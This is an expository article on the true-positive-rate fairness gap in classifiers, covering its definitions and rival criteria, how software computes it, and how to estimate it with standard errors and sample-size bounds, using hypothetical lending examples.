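# The true-positive-rate fairness gap and its behaviour in finite samples

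## True-positive rates, groups and samples

The fairness gap measures how unevenly a classifier recognises qualified people from different social groups. It is the largest absolute difference between any one group's true-positive rate and the rate for all groups combined. Auditors nearly always compute the gap from a limited dataset, often the one used to train the model, so the figure they report differs from the gap in the whole population.

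A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. A lender's classifier takes an application (income, employment, past debts) and returns "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers first compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and then approve everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The true label is what the classifier has to predict, here whether the applicant repays. The sensitive attribute is the characteristic an auditor uses to divide people into groups, and it often comes from the law. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, lists age, disability, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation among the characteristics that the UK Equality Act protects. It also distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone treats a person worse because of such a characteristic, from indirect discrimination,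 where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The fairness gap mainly concerns indirect discrimination, since a classifier that never receives the sensitive attribute can still refuse one group's good borrowers more often.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each of the four combinations of prediction and true label occurs. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives an invented example with 60 loan applicants in an orange group and 40 in a blue group.

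| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (would repay, predicted to repay) | 28 | 8 |
| False negatives (would repay, predicted to default) | 12 | 12 |
| False positives (would default, predicted to repay) | 8 | 4 |
| True negatives (would default, predicted to default) | 12 | 16 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive true label whom the classifier also labels positive. It uses only the top two rows. In the orange group, 40 people would repay and the classifier labels 28 of them positive, a TPR of 0.7. In the blue group, it labels 8 of 20 positive, a TPR of 0.4. The false-positive rate is the share of people with a negative true label whom the classifier labels positive. It uses only the bottom two rows and is 0.4 for orange and 0.2 for blue. The false-negative rate is one minus the TPR, so groups with equal TPRs also have equal false-negative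 rates.

Which outcome counts as "positive" is a convention. In lending it is usually repayment, which is a good outcome for the applicant, while in a tool that predicts whether a parolee will commit a new crime it is often the crime. Anyone who compares true-positive rates across the two fields has to check the coding first.

### Equal opportunity and its rivals

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that a classifier should have the same TPR in every group. They called this requirement equal opportunity. With Y for the true label and Ŷ for the classifier's output, it says that for any two groups a and b

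$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\ \text{group } a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\ \text{group } b).$$

The bar means "among people with", so the rate is calculated only over people with Y = 1. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where the positive label is the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. In lending, people who will repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whichever group they belong to. The requirement places no condition on people who will default.

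"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposed equal opportunity, which considers only people who merit the positive outcome, in response to demographic parity, which requires the classifier to approve the same share of every group, whatever the true labels. The paper repeated two objections to demographic parity from earlier work. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on the second group. Second, if repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a classifier that predicts repayment perfectly. Equal opportunity always allows a perfect classifier, because its TPR is 1 in every group.

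The idea predates 2016. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the debate over educational and employment tests that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1973, Nancy Cole defined a fair use of a test as one with equal TPRs across groups, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal TPRs together with equal true-negative rates. That combination is equivalent to what Hardt and colleagues called equalized odds, which requires the same TPR and the same false-positive rate in every group. Research on such definitions largely stopped soon after 1976, partly because nobody could say which of the competing criteria should be preferred.

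*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses a hypothetical mortgage example to show how one criterion can hold while another fails. A bank has records of 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repaid on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 did. Each cell below gives the rate for experienced workers, then the rate for young workers.

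| Classifier | Share approved | TPR | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| B | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.26 |

All three classifiers satisfy equal opportunity. Classifier B also satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity, while C does the reverse. Classifier A passes everything, but only because it approves defaulters as readily as repayers and so has no predictive value. The arithmetic behind this is short. If p is the share of a group who repay, then

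$$\text{share approved} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR},$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. When both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their approval shares differ by the difference in p multiplied by (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or the classifier is useless. The same identity, as *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) works out, means that a difference in approval shares does not fix the difference in TPRs, so an auditor who has measured one cannot read off the other.

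Demographic parity is still used in practice largely because it needs no true labels. Bargh and colleagues report that Dutch legal and professional frameworks rely on it for this reason. Equal opportunity suits cases where refusing a qualified person is especially harmful. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) includes the condition that reasonably accurate labels are available.

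The choice of fairness definition also affects a lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues applied the definitions to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, for a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single score threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black people who would not have defaulted qualified far less often than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

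### What the true-positive rate leaves out

Mortgage classifier C has equal TPRs and equal approval shares across the two groups, but it approves 26% of the young people who will default and 10% of the experienced people who will. An auditor who looks only at TPRs will miss this difference. It is unclear whether the higher approval rate helps or harms the young defaulters, since borrowers who default face fees, penalties and damaged credit.

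The TPR also does not measure calibration, which means that people with the same score repay at the same rate regardless of group. A lender might want both calibration and equal TPRs. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated classifier can equalise only one error rate across groups, such as the false-negative rate (and hence the TPR), and that the resulting classifier does no better than one that randomises some of an existing classifier's predictions. Calibration does not guarantee fair treatment either. A bank that scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, can produce calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy minority applicants in poorer areas.

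That last example comes from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), which also raises what is probably the most serious objection to equal opportunity. A group's error rates depend on how risk is spread within the group, as well as on how the lender treats its members. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact probability of repayment and approves everyone at 0.8 or above. Group X has 150 applicants at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6. Group Y has 100 at each level. In X about 135 + 30 = 165 people will repay, and the lender approves 135 of them, a TPR of 0.82. In Y about 90 + 60 = 150 will repay, and the lender approves 90 of them, a TPR of 0.60. The TPRs differ by 22 percentage points even though the lender applied the same threshold to everyone and knew each probability exactly.

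Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to approve people in Y with a 0.6 chance of repaying while refusing people in X with the same chance, or turn away safe applicants in X. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such adjustments can hurt the groups they are meant to protect, and they prefer that the lender treat equally risky people alike. In an expanded 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues add that a similar critique applies to rules that cap the difference in error rates instead of forbidding it.

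Hardt and colleagues had anticipated part of this. The applicants at 0.6 may be there only because the lender has poor information about them. Under a single threshold, that lack of information hurts good borrowers in the group, and if the group is small the lender has little reason to collect better data. Under equal opportunity the lender bears the cost through extra defaults, and can reduce it by collecting better data. This argument seems good where better data would separate the repayers from the defaulters, but much weaker where no data could improve on the 0.6 estimate. The confusion matrix cannot be used to tell which situation applies. Hardt and colleagues also constructed two cases with identical statistics for label, group and score, although the most accurate score draws directly on group membership in one and only on something like wealth in the other. They therefore offered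 their criterion as a way of finding concerns that need further scrutiny, and said that it cannot prove a predictor fair or unfair.

The recorded label may itself be unjust. Police may arrest people from two groups at different rates for the same offence, in which case rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending. Hardt and colleagues advise users to choose target variables they can trust and to examine them with knowledge of the field. This is sound advice, but users will not always be able to follow it. Lenders have a similar problem, because they see repayment only from people who received a loan.

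### Populations, datasets and chance

The definitions above concern probabilities, which nobody observes directly. Hardt and colleagues chose to ignore finite-sample effects, explaining that when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced, the eight parameters that describe the two-group case can be estimated very accurately from samples. That is reasonable for two large groups, but much less reasonable for a small minority, which is often the group an auditor most wants to know about. Garg and colleagues likewise warn that a real assessment would need far more people than the 100 in their table.

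The population is everyone to whom the lender might apply the classifier, including future applicants. The training set consists of the labelled cases to which a developer fits the classifier. A test set consists of separate labelled cases that the developer holds back and uses only to check the fitted classifier.

Statisticians usually treat a dataset as a series of independent random draws from the same population, so knowing who came up in one draw doesn't help predict who will come up in the next. An enormous urn can represent the people who would repay, with a white ball for each person the classifier approves and a black ball for each person it refuses. If 80% of the balls are white, a draw of 100 balls will contain 80 white ones on average, but 76 or 85 would not be surprising.

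The standard error is the typical size of this wobble, or more exactly the standard deviation of the estimate over many imagined repetitions of the draw. For a rate p measured on n people it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.04. Drawing 400 balls instead reduces it to 0.02, so halving the error takes four times the data. For a group's TPR, n is the number of people in that group whose true label is positive, so a dataset of a million applicants helps little if only 50 of them are repayers from that group.

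A 95% interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the population value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Any single interval either contains the population value or misses it. The simplest method extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so 80 white balls out of 100 give an interval from 0.72 to 0.88. This method becomes unreliable when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1.

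### A lender with three groups

A hypothetical lender has customers in groups A, B and C and wants to check a new classifier on past borrowers. These borrowers all received loans under an older procedure, so the lender knows who repaid, even among people the new classifier would refuse. The developer kept their records out of the training set. The records include 1,000 people who repaid, and the lender runs the classifier on each of them.

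| Group | People who repaid | Approved by the classifier | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 574 | 0.82 |
| B | 250 | 195 | 0.78 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| All | 1,000 | 804 | 0.804 |

The overall TPR counts every repayer once, so it is close to group A's rate; a plain average of the three group rates would be 0.767. Group C's rate is about ten percentage points below the overall rate. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the classifier rejects 30 in every 100 repayers from group C, compared with 18 in every 100 from group A, which would suggest that the lender has a fairness problem.

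But group C's rate is based on only 50 people. If the classifier had approved five more of them, the group's TPR would have been 0.80, higher than group B's. The classifier may also approve good borrowers from group C at a lower rate across thousands of future applicants. Or it may approve them at about the same rate as other good borrowers, and this sample happened to include unusually many of the people it refuses.

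## How the fairness gap is defined

The fairness gap reduces the lender's group rates to a single number. Write D_a for group a's deviation from the overall TPR and Δ for the gap:

$$D_a = \text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}, \qquad \Delta = \max_a |D_a|.$$

If everybody belongs to exactly one group, the overall TPR is the average of the group TPRs, weighted by group share π_a, the fraction of all positives who belong to group a. In the lender's case, the positives are the 1,000 people who repaid.

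| Group | Group share π_a | TPR | Deviation D_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.82 | +0.016 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.78 | −0.024 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.104 |

The fairness gap is therefore 0.104, and group C determines it. The pairwise gap R, the highest group TPR minus the lowest, is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12. The formulas are the same whether the rates describe a whole population or only a dataset.

Because Δ drops the sign, a gap of 0.104 could mean that the classifier approves one group's good borrowers either far more or far less often than other people's. An auditor who publishes Δ should also name the group and the direction.

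### How group size enters

Write TPR₋ₐ for the TPR of everyone outside group a. The overall TPR combines the group and everyone else:

$$\text{TPR} = \pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\text{TPR}_{-a}.$$

Subtracting this from TPR_a gives

$$D_a = (1-\pi_a)\,(\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_{-a}).$$

The classifier approves 769 of the 950 repayers outside group C, a rate of 0.809. Group C's rate is 0.109 lower, so its deviation is 0.95 × 0.109 = 0.104. The classifier approves 230 of the 300 repayers outside group A, a rate of 0.767. Group A's rate is 0.053 higher, but its deviation is only 0.016.

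The factor 1 − π_a appears because the auditor compares each group with an average that includes that group, and the larger the group, the closer the average is to the group's own rate. Suppose a classifier approves one group's good borrowers 10 percentage points less often than everyone else's. The group's deviation is −9.5 points if it makes up 5% of the good borrowers, −5 points if it makes up half, and −2 points if it makes up 80%.

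Δ can still reflect an injustice to a majority. In the 80% case, the remaining 20% of positives are on average 8 points above the overall rate, so Δ is at least 0.08. But an auditor who checks which group determines Δ will find a favoured minority, and may overlook that the classifier disadvantages most of the good borrowers.

The gap Δ also changes with the mix of customers. If the lender advertised among group C until each group supplied a third of the repayers, and the three TPRs stayed the same, the overall TPR would fall to 0.767 and Δ to 0.067. The pairwise gap would still be 0.12. An auditor who compares Δ between two lenders, or between two years, therefore also has to check each group's share of the repayers.

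More troublingly, Δ can shrink when the lender treats one group worse and no group better. Suppose the lender refuses 20 more of group B's repayers, so that group B's TPR falls from 0.78 to 0.70. The overall TPR falls to 0.784, group C is now only 0.084 below it, and Δ shrinks from 0.104 to 0.084. R does not change. A lender could lower its fairness gap this way without approving any more people, so it makes sense to publish the group TPRs alongside Δ.

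### The fairness gap and the pairwise gap

The two gaps can never be very far apart:

$$\Delta \le R \le 2\Delta.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the overall TPR is a weighted average of the group TPRs, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. Each group's TPR lies in the same range, which has width R, so no group's TPR can differ from the overall TPR by more than R.

For the right-hand inequality, split R at the overall TPR:

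$$R = (\text{highest TPR} - \text{TPR}) + (\text{TPR} - \text{lowest TPR}).$$

Each bracket is the size of one group's deviation, so it is at most Δ. The two brackets therefore sum to at most 2Δ, and they reach 2Δ only when the overall TPR is halfway between the highest and lowest group TPRs.

With two groups, 0 and 1, the relation is exact. Everyone outside group 0 is in group 1, so the identity for D_a gives |D_0| = π_1 R and |D_1| = π_0 R, and hence

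$$\Delta = \max(\pi_0, \pi_1)\cdot R.$$

| Split of the positives | Δ when R is 0.10 | Largest R that the limit Δ ≤ 0.05 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 95/5 | 0.095 | 0.053 |

A rule that caps Δ at 0.05 can allow two groups' TPRs to differ by more than 0.05. If two equally large groups have TPRs of 0.85 and 0.75, the overall TPR is 0.80. Each group is 0.05 away from the overall TPR, so the classifier passes, although the groups differ by 0.10. With a 95/5 split, the same rule allows a difference only slightly above 0.05.

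The factor of two matters when setting such a limit in software. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, covers the reductions method, which limits unfairness during training. It notes that under this method two groups can differ by up to twice the bound the user enters. A user who wants R to be at most 0.05 whatever the group sizes has to cap Δ at 0.025, which is nearly twice as strict as necessary when one group is very small.

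### The general max-gap form

Δ belongs to a wider family of measures. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, call its members max-gap metrics. They start from a function L that scores each person's treatment as 0 or 1. They average L within each group g, and then average the group results using weights w_g that add up to one:

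$$\bar L = \sum_g w_g\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid g], \qquad \text{max-gap} = \max_g \big|\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid g] - \bar L\,\big|.$$

Here 𝔼[L | g] is the average of L over the people in group g. The auditor chooses the weights, which can be population shares, equal weights or numbers that reflect a policy.

Δ results from setting L to 1 when the classifier returns the positive label, including only people whose true label is positive, and setting each weight to the group share π_a. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' example of equal opportunity includes only people whose true label is negative, which produces a gap in false-positive rates. To match Hardt and colleagues' definition, Y = 0 in that example has to be changed to Y = 1.

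The weights are each group's share of the positives, which can differ greatly from its share of the population. In the mortgage example, young workers are 25% of the people in the bank's records but only 9% of those who repaid. If a classifier approved young repayers 10 percentage points less often than experienced ones, the young group's deviation would be −9.1 points with the correct weights and −7.5 points with population shares.

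### Other ways to summarise the same rates

Researchers use many other summaries for the same purpose, some under the same name. These summaries give quite different numbers when applied to the lender's three TPRs.

| Summary | Value for the lender |
|---|---|
| Fairness gap Δ | 0.104 |
| Pairwise gap R | 0.120 |
| Largest difference between a group and everyone outside it | 0.109 |
| Largest deviation from the unweighted mean of the group TPRs | 0.067 |
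| Sum of the absolute deviations from the overall TPR | 0.144 |
| Average absolute deviation from the unweighted mean | 0.044 |
| Lowest TPR divided by highest TPR | 0.854 |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) gives formulas for the summaries that researchers and software tools use. Its version of the largest deviation measures from the unweighted mean of the group rates instead of the overall TPR, so a group of 50 people counts as much as a group of 700. This prevents a majority from dominating the reference, but the result then depends on how the auditor defines the groups. If the lender divided group A into two halves, each with a TPR of 0.82, the unweighted mean would rise from 0.767 to 0.78 and the largest deviation from 0.067 to 0.08. Δ would stay at 0.104, because the overall TPR does not depend on how the groups are defined.

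*Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) compares each group with everyone outside it. This is the same as dividing D_a by 1 − π_a, which removes the effect of the group's own size. This comparison is probably the closest to what people mean when they ask how much worse a classifier treats a group. But each group has its own reference rate, so the auditor can't place all the groups on one scale around a common rate.

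Another option is to compare every group with one reference group, as *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) does. The largest difference then depends on which group is the reference. It is 0.12 if the lender uses group A but 0.08 if it uses group B, because groups A and C lie on opposite sides of B and the auditor compares each only with B. The factor of two applies here too, because two groups that are each within the limit of the reference group can differ from each other by up to twice that limit.

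Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, use "fairness gap" for a different quantity. They compare the error rates of every pair of groups, separately for people with positive and with negative true labels, and take the largest difference. For positives alone this equals R, because a difference in false-negative rates is the same size as a difference in TPRs. But the maximum may come from the negatives. Mortgage classifier C has equal TPRs but different false-positive rates, so Δ is zero while their fairness gap is 0.16. A reader can't tell from the 0.16 alone whether the groups differ in how often good borrowers are refused or in how often bad ones are approved.

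Even when R covers only TPRs, it depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest TPRs. The TPRs of the groups in between could change to any values within that range without changing R, as group B's did when it fell to 0.70. R also doesn't show whether the group with the lowest TPR makes up 5% or 50% of the population.

*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) sums the absolute deviations of each group's TPR from the overall TPR. With two groups, the sum is π_1 R + π_0 R = R. With four equally large groups, two at the highest rate and two at the lowest, each deviation is R/2 and the sum is 2R. Han and colleagues tested their method on a tweet dataset with two groups and a dataset of short biographies with four, so the same pairwise gap could produce a larger score on the biographies.

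The biographies cover 28 professions, and a profession's TPR is the share of its members whom the classifier assigns to it. To combine the gaps across professions, Han and colleagues square each one, average the squares and take the square root. A gap of 0.5 in one profession and none in the other 27 would give a combined gap of only 0.094, so a small combined gap does not rule out a large one in a single profession.

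Averaging over groups has the same effect. If 19 of 20 equal-sized groups have a TPR of 0.80 and the other has 0.60, the largest deviation from the mean is 0.19, but the average absolute deviation is 0.019. An average is useful for describing how uneven a classifier is overall, but poor for finding one badly treated group. Lum and colleagues also list the variance, which is the average squared deviation apart from a small correction. For the lender it is 0.0037, which few decision-makers could interpret.

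**Ratios.** Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, argue that researchers should normally compare two groups by dividing their rates. They give the example of false-positive rates of 0.02 for Black people and 0.01 for white people in a tool that predicts crime. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, but the tool wrongly flags Black people twice as often. Yeh and colleagues define the ratio gap as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, and show that

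$$\text{ratio gap} = \frac{\text{difference}}{\text{larger rate}}.$$

No rate exceeds 1, so the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. Limiting the ratio gap to 0.1 therefore keeps the difference within 0.1, but limiting the difference does not limit the ratio gap. To see how much this matters in practice, researchers drew 1.5 million random sets of parameters for a simple classifier and measured both gaps on a dataset about reoffending, then did the same on one about political lies. For equal opportunity, models with the same difference had widely varying ratios, but for overall accuracy the two measures were nearly the same.

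Part of this argument is only a matter of scale, because 0.1 is a stricter limit on a ratio gap than on a difference. The case for ratios is strongest when the rates are small, which TPRs usually are not. Ratios also have a problem specific to equal opportunity, which is that they change depending on whether an auditor uses TPRs or false-negative rates, while the difference stays the same. For the lender's groups A and C, the ratio is 0.85 with TPRs and 0.60 with false-negative rates. Yeh and colleagues use false-negative rates for equal opportunity, while other tools divide TPRs, so anyone who reports a ratio has to state which rate it compares.

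Researchers seem to prefer differences largely out of habit. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams whose papers had used one of the two measures in training about their choice. All five said they had chosen the difference because earlier work had used it.

### What software computes

Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit for assessing fairness, can compute both Δ and R. Its function `equal_opportunity_difference` has a setting called `method` with two options:

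- `between_groups` subtracts the smallest group TPR from the largest, which gives R. This is the default.
- `to_overall` subtracts the overall TPR from each group's TPR and returns the largest absolute result, which gives Δ.

The lender would therefore get 0.12 if it kept the default setting and 0.104 if it chose `to_overall`. Fairlearn calculates the overall value from the whole dataset, so every positive counts once, as in the definition of Δ. A separate Fairlearn function returns the ratio version, the smallest group TPR divided by the largest, and has the same two options.

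Ignite, a library for PyTorch, also subtracts the lowest group value from the highest, but it ignores groups with nobody in the data. AIF360, a toolkit from IBM, requires the user to name a privileged group and returns the TPR of the unprivileged group minus that of the privileged one, so a negative value means that the unprivileged group has the lower TPR. Comparing "equal opportunity difference" across these tools may therefore mean comparing R with a signed difference, neither of which is Δ.

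### What recent papers report

Papers from 2026 mostly compare groups' TPRs with one another and seldom with the overall TPR. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, report the absolute difference between the TPRs of two groups and describe such gaps as standard. They studied models that learn from many tables and then make predictions on a new one without further training. Across 120 tasks built from US survey data, the average difference was 0.098 for an existing model, TabPFNv2.5, and 0.025 for the version of their own model trained most strongly for fairness. With two groups, Δ lies between half of R and R, so the first figure corresponds to an average Δ between 0.049 and 0.098. To get two groups, Kenfack and colleagues split age at 25 and kept only White and Black Americans in the tasks about race, so their results don't cover how the models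 treat people of other races.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* also compares two groups but keeps the sign of the difference, which shows which group has the higher TPR. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) takes the absolute difference between two groups and, for equalized odds, averages it over the positive and negative classes. For mortgage classifier C, that average is 0.08, half of Chang and Shokri's maximum for the same predictions.

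With more than two groups, the gap is usually the highest rate minus the lowest. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses this definition for groups that combine two attributes, such as Black women and white men. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) flags a disparity when the highest group value exceeds the lowest by more than a set threshold. Its measure divides the number of false positives by everyone in the group, whereas the usual false-positive rate divides by the people whose true label is negative. The same formula applied to true positives would give the TPR multiplied by the share of the group whose true label is positive, so two groups with equal TPRs could still be flagged.

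Medical researchers often have a natural comparison group. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtract each group's TPR from that of a reference group chosen in advance. When they select a model, they count only shortfalls, so a group that does better than the reference does not add to the unfairness score. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to combine several groups, and try three ways: an average weighted by group size, an average that treats groups equally, and the maximum. If the lender took group A as its reference and measured group size by the number of repayers, the three methods would give gaps of 0.053, 0.08 and 0.12. With a limit of 0.10, the same classifier would pass on both averages and fail on the maximum.

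## Estimating one group's deviation from data

The lender's figure of −0.104 for group C comes from one sample of 1,000 repayers, and another sample would give a different figure. This variation is easiest to calculate when the classifier is fixed and the data are fresh, meaning that the developer did not use them to build the classifier. The only source of randomness is then which people are in the sample.

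### From records to a deviation

To estimate a deviation, an auditor keeps only the positives, counts how many of each group's n_a positives the classifier approves (call this k_a, which is 35 out of 50 for group C), divides, and subtracts the overall TPR. In symbols, with a hat to mark an estimate,

$$\hat D_a = \frac{k_a}{n_a} - \frac{\sum_b k_b}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator because it replaces every probability in the definition of D_a with the matching fraction in the sample. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the same approach with soft labels, which give each person's probability of being positive instead of a yes or no. Its estimator adds up these probabilities over the approved people in a group instead of counting the positive people among them.

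Once n_a is known, k_a follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n_a tosses of a biased coin. The estimated rate k_a/n_a is therefore correct on average, and its variance (the squared standard error) is TPR_a(1 − TPR_a)/n_a. Neither defaulters nor repayers from groups A and B make the estimate of group C's rate more precise.

The coin-tossing model can fail in two ways. If the records include several loans to the same household, the draws are not independent, and 50 records carry less information than 50 records from unrelated people would. And if the developer fitted the classifier to these same records, its approvals already reflect their labels, which usually makes the gap look too small.

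### The standard error of a deviation

The overall TPR includes the group's own members, so the two rates in a deviation move together, and an auditor can't simply add their variances. The identity D_a = (1 − π_a)(TPR_a − TPR₋ₐ) gets round this, because it compares the group with everyone outside it. No person is in both sets, so the two rates are independent and the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances:

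$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D_a) = (1-\pi_a)^2\left[\frac{\text{TPR}_a(1-\text{TPR}_a)}{n_a} + \frac{\text{TPR}_{-a}(1-\text{TPR}_{-a})}{n-n_a}\right].$$

For group C, the first term in the brackets is 0.70 × 0.30 / 50 = 0.0042. The second is much smaller, at 0.809 × 0.191 / 950 = 0.00016. Multiplying their sum by 0.95² gives 0.0039, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.063. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for group C's deviation is −0.104 ± 0.123.

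| Group | Positives | Deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | +0.016 | 0.009 | −0.001 to +0.033 |
| B | 250 | −0.024 | 0.022 | −0.068 to +0.020 |
| C | 50 | −0.104 | 0.063 | −0.227 to +0.019 |

All three intervals include zero. The sample is compatible with the classifier approving group C's good borrowers as often as everyone else's, or 20 percentage points less often. Each interval covers one group alone, so an auditor who wants all three to hold at once needs wider ones.

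The overlap between a group and the overall rate matters most for large groups. If all groups have the same TPR, the formula simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D_a) = (1-\pi_a)\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_a},$$

which is the variance of the group's own rate, reduced by the factor 1 − π_a. An auditor who ignored the overlap and added the variances of group A's rate and the overall rate would get a standard error of 0.019, more than twice the correct value. For group C the same mistake gives 0.066 instead of 0.063.

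These formulas treat the group shares as fixed. The shares would vary slightly in a new sample, but for group C this adds only about 0.0000006 to a variance of 0.0039.

### How many positives are enough

An auditor can run the calculation backwards to find how many positives a given precision requires. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to a margin ε and solving for the number of positives gives

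$$n_a = \frac{1.96^2\;\text{TPR}_a(1-\text{TPR}_a)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a TPR near 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 positives. The formula treats the binomial distribution as a bell curve (the normal approximation) and requires a rough guess of the TPR in advance.

Hoeffding's inequality needs neither. It says that for any TPR and any number of positives,

$$\Pr\!\left(\left|\frac{k_a}{n_a} - \text{TPR}_a\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n_a\varepsilon^2}.$$

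Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n_a = ln(40)/(2ε²), or 738 positives for a margin of 0.05. Part of the increase comes from assuming nothing about the TPR, since even the normal approximation would need 385 positives at the worst-case TPR of 0.5. The rest comes from requiring a guarantee that holds exactly at every sample size. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) applies the inequality to a related quantity, the chance that a positive label in a disadvantaged group is recorded as negative, and gives 184 positives for a margin of 0.10.

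The last column below is for a group that makes up 5% of the population and 10% of whose members are positive, so one record in 200 is useful.

| Margin | Positives, normal approximation (TPR near 0.8) | Positives, Hoeffding | Records needed for the normal figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 62 | 185 | 12,400 |
| 0.05 | 246 | 738 | 49,200 |
| 0.02 | 1,537 | 4,612 | 307,400 |

The normal figure is good enough for most planning, while proofs and formal guarantees usually need a bound like Hoeffding's. But 49,200 records is slightly optimistic, because that many records contain 246 of the group's positives on average, so about half of all such datasets would contain fewer. To be 95% sure of getting at least 246, the auditor needs about 54,500 records.

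An auditor who can sample the group directly needs far fewer records. Since one member in ten is positive, about 2,460 records from the group would supply 246 positives. The sample would then overrepresent the group, so the auditor would have to calculate the overall TPR by weighting each group's TPR by its share of the population's positives.

### Groups with few positives or none

If a sample contains no positives from a group, its TPR is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Returning 0 in this case creates a large gap that the data don't support, and skipping the group removes it from the audit. This is a practical problem even with fairly large datasets. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, compared how well a model recognised the occupations of men and women. For one analysis they had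 to drop 15 of 28 occupations, including attorney, accountant and software engineer, because in at least one sample the model had not predicted the occupation for anybody of one gender.

When a group has only a few positives, its TPR can be estimated, but the usual interval can be badly wrong. If the classifier approves all five of a group's positives, the estimated TPR is 1, the estimated variance is 1 × 0 / 5 = 0, and the interval has zero width. An exact binomial interval avoids this. It contains every TPR that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower. For five approvals out of five, the lower end is the TPR p for which p⁵ = 0.025, so the interval runs from 0.48 to 1. Exact intervals are somewhat wider than necessary because counts are whole numbers and the method guarantees at least the stated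 coverage.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, does not solve the problem. It draws new samples from the original one with replacement, recalculates the rate each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that such intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples, and a study of college students shows how they fail. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of adjusting a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will succeed. Only 42 of the 42,138 test records belonged to students of unknown gender, a category that included non-binary students and missing data. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 succeeded.

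The model correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18, a TPR of 0.667, compared with 0.966 for women and 0.931 for men. The bootstrap interval ran from 0.43 to 0.88, and the exact interval would run from 0.41 to 0.87, so the two roughly agree here. After one of the adjustments, the model got all 18 right. Every bootstrap sample then contained only correct predictions, so the bootstrap interval shrank to a single point at 1.00. The exact interval would run from 0.81 to 1.

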